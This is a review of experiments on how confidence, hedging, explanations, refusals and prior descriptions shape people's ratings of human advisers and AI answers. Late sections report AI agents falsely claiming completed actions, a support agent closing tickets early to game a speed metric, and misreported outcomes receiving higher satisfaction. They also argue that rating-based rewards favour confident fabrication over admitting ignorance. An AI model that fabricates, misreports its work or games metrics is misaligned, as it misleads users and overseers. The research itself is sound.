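Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated how confident an adviser sounded from how certain the advice was. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the outcome of a game, and either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Advisers who said they were "not sure" got lower ratings, as in earlier research. But people did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more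 likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they tended to pick the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who offered certainty. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

Uncertain advice can even be more persuasive. In all but one of the studies in which Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this, people were at least somewhat more likely to swap their own numerical forecast for an adviser's if the adviser's number came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value.

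These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a hedge can express doubt about the speaker's own knowledge or about the event itself. "I'm not sure, but" expresses the first kind, and people rate the speaker lower for it. A well-informed person might express the second kind by saying "There is a 70% chance". The distinction may also matter for expressions of certainty, since *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports that the impersonal version convinces people more. It doesn't remove all of the conflict, though, because both of Price and Stone's advisers stated probabilities and students still favoured the more extreme one.

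It is also unclear how far the tolerance for probabilities extends. People expect a game to be hard to predict, but a shop can look up whether it has paid a refund. A customer who hears "There's a 70% chance we've paid it" may reasonably wonder why nobody checked. A finding by Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, fits this concern. Reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain.

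In one of Price and Stone's experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, so the two results can both be true, but together they don't give a simple rule about who is vulnerable to confident advice.

### When errors come to light

Confidence is riskier for a speaker whose mistakes become known. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. The same group later argued that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they learn otherwise.

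Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when evidence of an adviser's accuracy is free, missing or expensive. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their head and shoulders and earned lottery tickets for accurate guesses. A fictional adviser offered an estimate for each photograph, with a stated confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%. For five photographs in a row, the adviser was either always right or always wrong.

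In the first experiment, 184 people saw the true weight after each guess. Errors lowered every adviser's credibility rating, but they lowered it more for confident advisers, who averaged 2.23, against 2.84 for unconfident advisers who made the same errors. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones were rated slightly higher, at 4.00 against 3.67.

Sah and colleagues' second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser had been right. With free feedback, overconfidence again backfired. With no feedback, participants couldn't tell whether the advice was right, so its accuracy made no difference. They rated confident advisers as more credible (3.54 to 3.20) and followed them much more closely. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own estimate) to 1 (adopting the adviser's), they moved an average of 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for the others.

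A third group could give up one lottery ticket to find out whether the adviser was right about the next photograph. Those with a confident adviser did so about 13% of the time, and those with an unconfident adviser about 32% of the time. Participants also followed the confident adviser more (0.77 versus 0.54), although their credibility ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Someone's rating of an adviser can therefore understate how much the adviser's confidence influenced them.

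The feedback purchases also suggest that a booster could lower the chance of noticing an error in the guessing condition, because people are less likely to check an adviser who sounds sure.

It is less clear why Price and Stone's students, who also learned how the stocks had done, still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students were less attentive because they had no money at stake. The gap between the advisers was also only 15 points, compared with 65 in the weight experiments, and mild overconfidence may be hard to spot.

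These experiments involved no AI, so the preference for fluent and confident answers is not specific to AI, and raters probably bring it with them. The experiments did not measure how strongly it affects ratings of written AI answers. A chat window is more like Rogers and Norton's Study 4 than a live debate, because the question stays on screen and the reader is usually the person who asked it. That should make a dodged question easier to notice, but it does not make a factual error easier to notice.

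## Experiments on how wording and presentation change ratings of AI answers

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tried to measure how an answer's tone affects people who evaluate language models, and they knew of no earlier work on the question. Since then, other researchers have varied an answer's length, the doubt it expresses, its manner, and what people hear about the model before they use it.

The experiments measure different outcomes. Some measure satisfaction. Others measure trust, meaning how competent or dependable the system seems, or perceived accuracy, meaning how likely people think an answer is to be right. Others measure reliance, meaning whether people use the answer. Results can differ between these measures, as they did for credibility ratings and reliance in the weight-guessing experiments.

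### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking's team had several language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They added hidden instructions to the requests to vary the tone. One instruction was to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to answer with authority. Two more varied the complexity of the language. Separate groups of paid annotators then judged the 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second looked for seven kinds of error, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity.

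Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. An assertive tone did not necessarily raise the scores, because good answers may come across as more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues point out. Their instructions to the third group make this more likely, because annotators had to score how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer tends to be persuasive in any tone.

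The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause, since the researchers chose the tone. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality scores, and those written under the assertive one scored slightly above normal. But the instructions also changed what the answers said, so the low scores could reflect content as well as tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given that instruction explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

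The team also checked whether annotators missed more errors in assertive answers. They compared the annotators' error rates with their own careful labels, leaving out refusals. The results for factual errors were:

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

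Annotators marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers counted the most errors there. If the two sets of labels are comparable, and every error the annotators marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The false approval rate for assertive answers would then be at least 91%. Changing the tone from cautious to assertive would lower q in the guessing condition from 0.57 to 0.09.

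The instructions told annotators to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was about £13 an hour. That works out to less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

The weak point of this comparison is the researchers' own labels. The people who made them knew the hypothesis and could recognize the tone of each answer, and they concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The samples were also small. The 300 answers they checked covered five versions of the instructions, about 60 each, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly six and fourteen errors. The cautious answers were often shorter too, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The exact catch rates are therefore uncertain. It is more certain that annotators marked fewer errors in assertive answers,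 and nothing in the researchers' labels suggests that those answers contained fewer errors.

A general impression of an answer can also affect how many errors people find in it. Hosking's team included some replies that a model had written to a different request. These replies were irrelevant but no less true, and the annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these replies. People seem to find more wrong with an answer they have already decided is bad, so a pleasing tone might lead them to find fewer errors by improving their first impression.

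### Perceived accuracy and the model's own confidence

Users normally don't see the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with perceived accuracy, measured as people's estimates of the chance that an answer was right. The 301 participants each read 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia, along with a model's answer and explanation, before giving their estimates.

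The researchers used two measures. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the estimates into groups of similar size, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) × |average estimate_m − share right_m|

Here n_m is the number of estimates in group m and N is the total number of estimates. If people's estimates in one group averaged 90% but only 60% of the answers were right, that group would add 0.30 times its share of the estimates (n_m/N). Perfect calibration gives 0.

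The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
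| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. When people misjudged the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers, they mostly overestimated it.

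The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger pool they came from. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which depends only on whether participants gave higher estimates to right answers than to wrong ones.

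In a second experiment, each answer opened with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Perceived accuracy rose with each step up in stated confidence or explanation length. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra words made people more confident without helping them spot errors. In the annotation study by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores also rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

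The last column of the table shows what might happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this without building such a model. They kept only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get good results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new data. But for GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.65 and calibration error averaged 0.20 over all the cut-offs they tried, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

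Matched wording did not help people answer the questions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants read the model's answer and then chose their own, which was the same as the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell people which answer is right, but it could still be useful to a developer who collects ratings, since raters can score doubtful answers lower without being able to correct them.

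Ordinary tone is a poor guide to a model's confidence. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) examined explanations that models wrote when judging whether political statements were true. How assertive an explanation sounded was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, and when that certainty was low, the explanations were far more assertive than it justified. Developers have since replaced the models used in this study and in the one by Steyvers's team.

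### Why hedges sometimes change nothing

Other evidence also indicates that a hedge about a particular answer makes people more careful with it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kim and colleagues that measured reliance and found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" could reduce it. This fits the finding that human advisers get lower ratings when they say they are "not sure".

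Two larger studies of trust found no such effect. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025) varied how human a chatbot's language was and whether it stated uncertainty. Neither significantly changed how far the 606 participants trusted it. *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues) tested a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer warning that its training data was uncertain made no difference to how trustworthy 508 people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

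The difference in the outcomes measured may explain much of this. A person can doubt one answer without thinking less of the system that gave it, and may even respect the system more for expressing uncertainty. A disclaimer about training data also applies equally to everything a chatbot writes, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

Opposite reactions could also cancel out in an average. In an experiment with 24 people, Aalborg University researchers found that confident answers raised trust, especially in the chatbot's competence, and that people more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source of information. But some participants lost trust when it sounded too assertive, particularly if it couldn't back up its claims, and some found "I'm not sure" honest. With so few participants, these comments can only suggest an explanation. A larger study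 could test it by checking whether hedges make trust ratings more spread out even when the average stays the same.

A developer can't tell from any of these results whether hedging makes users less likely to give an answer a thumbs-up. A user might rely less on a hedged answer but like it just as much, or rely on it but find the hedge annoying.

### Which explanations people believe

In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, even though a bad argument should help people spot a wrong conclusion. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, sources worked better because they could help people reject wrong answers. But both could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

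Sources help only if people look at them critically. In *Is That Clear?*, participants opened at least one source for fewer than half of the answers. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes gave good scores to answers with references of mediocre credibility, and they valued credible sources even when these had little to do with the topic. A list of respectable references can therefore act as a surface feature that influences ratings. The evaluators were also satisfied with some answers that offered no concrete solution.

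In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured which properties of an AI's explanation are associated with its answer being correct and which with people choosing that answer. They ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players formed teams with AI agents. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer without the AI, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of two AI teammates before giving a final answer for points. The outcome measure was the players' reliance on the AI teammates, recorded over 1,440 decisions.

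The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone could predict whether the AI's answer was correct, and whether the players chose it:

| Predicts that the answer is correct | Accuracy | Predicts that players choose it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | 76% | Presence of quotations | 70% |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 72% | Similarity in meaning | 66% |
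| | | Word overlap | 63% |

Only one predictor ranked in the top six on both sides: whether the explanation was based on evidence, such as specific clues in the question. In one round, one AI teammate agreed with the players' answer and reported 95% confidence. The other gave a different answer with 80% confidence but cited the text of the question in its explanation. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because they trusted its citation more.

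The comparison is a little unfair to the players because the language model that scored the explanations for understanding and coherence may have drawn on knowledge the players lacked. Anyone can see word overlap, but judging whether an explanation reflects an understanding of a hard question may require knowing the answer. The study was also observational, and agents that wrote good explanations may have had easier questions, so the figures do not show that adding quotations would make people choose an answer.

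However, these players gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. Teams of players and AI agents got 81.7% of answers right, compared with 42.8% for the players' first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. But when one AI teammate repeated a player's mistake, the player failed to adopt the other teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

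The players also improved with practice. When their AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. The players knew the subject, had points at stake and saw how their teammates performed from round to round, much like the people in the weight-guessing experiments who got free feedback. A paid annotator or a casual user usually has none of these advantages.

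### Fluency, warmth and politeness

A 2023 preprint by Kabir and colleagues is often cited as an example of good writing hiding bad content. It compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers that people had written. As Hosking and colleagues summarize it, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones 39% of the time. Kabir's team attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Because 39% is less than half, these people did not favour ChatGPT overall. The two percentages also don't show how many of the preferred answers were wrong, and results from a 2023 chatbot provide little evidence about the coding ability of current models.

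Pauses and "um"s lowered the ratings of the candidate in the mock debate, but they can raise the ratings of a machine. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people played a game with help from a speech agent. Afterward, they tended to rate the hesitant agent as more competent and more dependable than the fluent one, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that hesitation suited the game because its information was ambiguous. If so, listeners were treating the "um"s as a sign of honest uncertainty, like a hedge. A designer who added "um"s for effect would be exploiting that interpretation, and the researchers warn against doing so in fields such as health care and finance.

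A chatbot's friendliness may also affect how readily people believe it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, raise the concern that a conversational style persuades people to trust what they read, and ask whether a built-in way to verify answers would help. A related information-seeking experiment suggests that it would help only some people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave participants fact-checking tools, but many still relied on the chatbot. Some always checked and others never did, so the decision depended mainly on the person. Warmth had a separate effect, making people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

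Politeness seems to have had the opposite effect in another experiment. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help, and the polite version made them less susceptible to its false answers. Politeness is different from warmth, since a chatbot can be courteous without being affectionate, but the two results show that a pleasant manner doesn't always make people more gullible.

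A chatbot can also recover some credibility after a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot gave people false information. Then the chatbot itself, an expert chatbot, or a web page corrected it. People rated the first chatbot as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself. It made no difference whether the outside correction came from the expert chatbot or the web page. One participant who saw the chatbot correct itself reported losing no trust in it.

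Confident witnesses have been found to lose credibility when their errors come to light, and this experiment shows that it also matters who reveals the error. But all the participants learned about the mistake, so the study gives no evidence that an assistant would gain from admitting an error that users would never discover themselves.

### What people hear about a model beforehand

Things outside an answer can affect its rating. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Beforehand, each person saw a page introducing the model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw an accurate page, another third saw one describing a better model than theirs, and the rest saw one describing a worse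 model.

All participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Before and after the tasks, they gave the model one rating for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. These ratings are of the model as a whole and are closer to trust than to satisfaction with a particular answer.

As expected, before the tasks, people who had read about a better model rated theirs at 5.46 out of 7 for intelligence, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a worse one. The two groups' ratings moved closer together after the tasks, but Morabito and colleagues report that a gap remained. Their main results include significance tests for the initial gap but not for the remaining one, so the size of the remaining gap is less certain.

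The description of the model had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, though better models did lead to better work. The description did affect how people worked, at least on the acronyms. Those who expected a strong model sent shorter and more frequent messages. They also relied on the model more, as measured by the similarity of their acronyms to the model's own wording, which was about twice as high (0.32 against 0.17).

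The researchers also examined what predicted changes in people's views of a model's usefulness and intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted these changes, with standardized coefficients (which run from about −1 to 1 here) of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence. So did a gain in people's confidence in their own ability to do the tasks with the model, at 0.47 and 0.36. The quality of the finished work did not significantly predict either change, with coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11.

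Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers measured quality. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30. The human raters agreed with each other no better, since it is hard to judge objectively how funny an acronym is. A measure this noisy will predict almost anything poorly. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's opinion of it improved, although the researchers collected the two judgements at different times and on different scales.

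Morabito's team concludes that votes on public leaderboards reflect expectations at least as much as they reflect the models. The experiment does not support that conclusion for Arena, where people vote before seeing the models' names. The team recommends hiding names but notes that users might still recognize a model from its style. The result applies more directly to the thumbs-up button in a product, where users know which model they are using and have probably seen it advertised.

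### When the assistant asks questions first

Many assistants now ask what a user wants before answering. Zheng and colleagues tested how this affects satisfaction, trust and reliance in one experiment. The 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, with a list of requirements in view. For half, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their choices in its answer. The other half got an answer straight away.

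Each participant received three answers, and two of them broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a self-install lock within a week might be offered one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. The researchers chose this kind of error because factual mistakes were too hard to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error, although sources were available.

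| Outcome | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant, but trust ratings did not differ significantly. A developer who surveyed only trust would have concluded that the questions did not change how people treat the answers, while a survey of satisfaction alone would have shown an improvement but would not have shown the rise in the false approval rate from 39% to 52%.

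With questions, people accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers. They did not become worse at telling the two apart, as the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. They also had some reason to be more satisfied, because the answers suited them better. The share of answers they asked to change because of their preferences fell from 19% to 11%.

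When the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, participants accepted more of the answers (60%, against 43% when it was elsewhere) and named the mistake less often (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the participant has answered a question about part of the task, that part feels settled. But those parts of the answer also followed the participant's stated preference, which may have made them look right. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

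At the end, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the mistake, 90% when they said they had only suspected something was wrong, and 92% when they said they had noticed nothing. Such recollections are unreliable, but if they are roughly right, a vague suspicion did little to stop people from approving a wrong answer.

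## Experiments comparing wrong answers, refusals and false reports of success

Whether an AI gets better ratings by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know depends largely on how raters score "I don't know" compared with a wrong answer. Few researchers have asked the same people to rate both. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so with 599 people in the United States.

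### True answers, fabrications and refusals

Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. After each question, a reply appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written all the replies months earlier. Every question had a true answer, which the researchers checked by hand, and a fabricated one modelled on it. Two other AI models had to agree that the fabricated answer was not just a rewording of the true one. Each participant saw only one kind of reply to a given question.

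The refusals read "I'm [or I am] unable to answer that question". For two of the five groups, the refusal also included a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Group | True answers | Fabrications | Refusals | Average satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
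| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, true answers scored highest for satisfaction, fabrications second and refusals last. Participants rated fabrications about 0.8 points lower than true answers for accuracy, on another five-point scale, so they were not simply mistaking fabrications for the truth. The gap in satisfaction was similar, at 0.75 points.

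The group that saw no refusals gave an average rating of 3.38. Half of its replies were true and half were fabricated, so a gap of 0.75 between them implies averages of about 3.75 for true answers and 3.0 for fabrications. Unexplained refusals averaged 1.23, nearly 1.8 points below fabrications. Because 1 was the lowest possible score, at least three quarters of these refusals must have received a 1.

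Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals by 0.68 points. For frequent refusals the gain was 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't compensate for a system that keeps failing to answer. Repetition might also explain the result. People in the frequent group saw each of the two reasons twice, compared with once in the rare group, and a stock phrase may be less convincing the second time.

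Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They were right not to treat refusals as a sign of reliability, because every system in this experiment fabricated half of the answers it gave, however often it refused. The test would be worth repeating with a system that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong, and with enough feedback for participants to learn this.

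### What refusals cost a system

Two explained refusals lowered the average satisfaction over all 18 replies from 3.38 to 3.21, a difference that was only just significant. In effect, they had replaced one true answer and one fabrication. A better system would refuse only when it was about to fabricate. If both refusals had replaced fabrications, the scores above imply an average of about 3.25, which is still below 3.38. A developer who compared the two versions by average rating would therefore choose the one with two more fabrications.

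In a survey at the end, however, the five groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the whole system on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was. This is weak evidence that refusals do no harm, because the survey could easily have missed a drop as small as the one in the ratings per reply. Each group had only about 120 people, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.96. Each participant also used only one system and had nothing to compare it with.

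Refusals did affect the final ratings of participants with a high "need for cognitive closure", which means a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from fabrications. They rated the true answers 0.72 points more accurate, compared with a difference of 0.93 points among participants with a low need for closure.

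### What the experiment leaves out

Participants had not asked the questions themselves and earned $2.94 whatever ratings they gave, so a false answer about health or law did them no harm. They gave all their ratings before a closing debrief, so nobody lowered a score after acting on a fabrication and discovering the mistake. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiments, which rewarded accuracy, confident advisers lost the most credibility when people saw their errors. Fabrications might lose much of their advantage over refusals if raters were also rewarded for accuracy and shown the errors.

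The satisfaction question was "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" A refusal contains no answer, so people may have rated refusals low partly for that reason, and not necessarily because they would rather have read something false.

The refusals were also about as unhelpful as an honest reply can be. A real assistant might give part of the answer, suggest where to look or ask the user a question. Wester and colleagues, cited by Nahar and colleagues, found that brief denials frustrated people more than informative ones. A shop's assistant that replied "I can't see your account, but the refunds team can check it today" would probably score well above 1.2. The experiment also had no hedged answers, so it does not show whether "I think it's this, but I'm not certain" would score closer to a plain answer or to a refusal.

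The researchers asked participants how confident the AI seemed. Participants rated true answers as the most confident, followed by fabrications and then refusals. Perceived confidence was positively correlated with satisfaction. This correlation doesn't establish that a confident tone makes people more satisfied, because they may have read confidence into answers they already believed.

Another gap is that the guessing condition requires the rating people give to errors they have noticed, but the average of 3.0 for fabrications combines errors that participants noticed with errors they missed. Suppose the missed ones scored 3.75, like true answers. If people noticed 30% of the fabrications, the noticed ones must have averaged about 1.25, no better than an unexplained refusal. If they noticed 60%, the noticed ones would have averaged about 2.5. Guessing improves ratings as long as fabrications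 score higher than refusals overall, but these ratings don't show whether people prefer an error they have noticed to no answer at all.

### Falsehoods that people knew were false

An earlier study, *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), tested that preference more directly, because its participants knew which answer was false. It included four experiments with a total of 300 people. In one, participants chose between a response with its false statements marked and a response without marks. In another, they chose between a confident falsehood and an admission that the model didn't know. The other two repeated these comparisons but also required participants to judge whether statements were true.

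Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues report that 61% of users preferred unmarked falsehoods to marked ones, and 69% preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. Both preferences weakened slightly when people had to judge truth, but stayed high, so a failure to think about accuracy can't fully explain them.

Some people who chose an answer they knew to be false may have found it more interesting to read, or may have thought it at least gave them something to look up. Choosing an answer in an experiment is also different from acting on it, so someone who picked the false one might still want the truth about their own refund.

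A reward model would still learn from these choices, whatever the reasons behind them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 69% preference for the confident falsehood corresponds to scoring it 0.8 points higher than the admission of ignorance. In the guessing condition, this means r_none is below r_bad, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The experiment supports this ordering for most users, though nearly a third preferred the admission.

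Prompting people to think about accuracy may affect some kinds of rating more than others. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people could like, dislike or share true and fabricated AI answers. A warning increased dislikes but had a negligible effect on likes. If the same happened with the buttons under a chat reply, a developer who counted only thumbs-up ratings would see no benefit from the warning.

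### Vague replies that pass for answers

Raters can recognize a vague reply as a non-answer only by comparing it with the question and seeing what is missing. The little evidence available suggests that they often rate such replies leniently.

The three evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* read four chatbots' replies to a question about passengers' rights and refunds when a bus is late. All three were satisfied with DeepSeek's 910-word reply, although it was vague about reimbursement. They were less satisfied with the 386-word reply from LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, and complained that LeChat had not taken concrete information about refunds from the bus company's website.

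LeChat's reply had more serious faults. It relied on rules for air travel, offered refund options unrelated to delays and gave the wrong phone number for the company. The evaluators reported none of these faults. The shorter reply apparently lost points for lacking detail, not for its errors.

Another question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education, but the charter did not exist. Gemini correctly said so, but then listed changes drawn from other UNESCO documents, and no evaluator objected. The chatbots often offered related material when they lacked the information requested, and the evaluators rarely marked them down for it. Rogers and Norton's listeners were also tolerant when a candidate answered a similar question instead of the one asked.

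These examples can't show how large the effect is, or even that vagueness caused it. The three evaluators belonged to the research team, and they never saw an equally long but specific version of DeepSeek's reply, or one that said the chatbot didn't know. A stranded passenger might also reasonably value 910 words on passengers' rights in general.

### False reports from AI agents

A reply that claims success is harder to judge, because it answers the question and only the outcome can prove it wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 accounts of failures by AI agents in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. In 10.3% of them, the agent reported actions it never took. One user described a customer-support agent whose operators measured how fast it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers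 had said whether their problems were fixed.

Reddit posts can't show how satisfied people are with false reports of success, since only users who discover the truth can complain. A follow-up survey of 73 experienced users gives some idea of how many might not discover it. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. However, these were opinions about written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure.

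In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected satisfaction ratings before and after users could see what an AI agent had done. The agents worked in a web browser on 74 tasks, such as finding information or sending an offer on a copy of a freelancing site. A language model played the users, with 44 profiles that differed in age, education, income and other traits. When an agent finished, the simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether it believed the task was done. If the task was meant to change something on a website, the user then saw the actual changes and judged again.

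Agents failed 800 of these website tasks. The simulated users at first judged 56% of the failed tasks complete, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Some failed tasks were judged complete because of false reports, and others because the user had asked the agent to stop and let them review a draft. The automatic checker counted the stop as a failure even though the agent had done what the user wanted.

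To examine false reports separately, Li and colleagues took the website tasks on which an agent did worse for a simulated user than it had with the original instructions, and set aside the stops that users had asked for. That left 205 cases:

| Agent's final report | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Judged done |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported the outcome | 3.47 | 55% |
| Did not misreport it | 3.13 | 41% |

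Lang and colleagues' theory of deceptive inflation predicts this pattern. But the researchers did not randomly assign which agents would misreport. An agent that had almost finished might be more likely to claim success and might also deserve a higher rating for the parts it got right. A cleaner test would show all raters the same failed attempt, with a truthful report for half of them and a false one for the other half.

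The simulated users limit the result further. One model, GPT-5.6-terra, played all of them, so the 205 ratings are not independent opinions. Li and colleagues warn that simulated ratings cannot replace those of real users, and cite work by Zhou and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with 451 people and found the simulated ones politer and wordier. A polite simulator may forgive failures that would annoy a person. A real user might also open the website and check it before rating, which these simulated users could not do at first. Human raters who see only the report could well be misled too, but we cannot estimate how much from the 0.34-point difference.

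### Human ratings of failed customer service

The closest evidence from human raters comes from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers. Three people rated 150 conversations in which AI agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers. The raters did not know whether the agent had completed the task. An automatic check had already determined this, based mainly on whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's database.

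The panel gave a satisfaction rating of at least 5 out of 7 to 23 of the 86 conversations in which the agent failed and 17 of the 64 in which it succeeded, or about 27% of each. The satisfaction ratings therefore did not indicate whether the customer got what they needed, and neither did the same panel's ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness.

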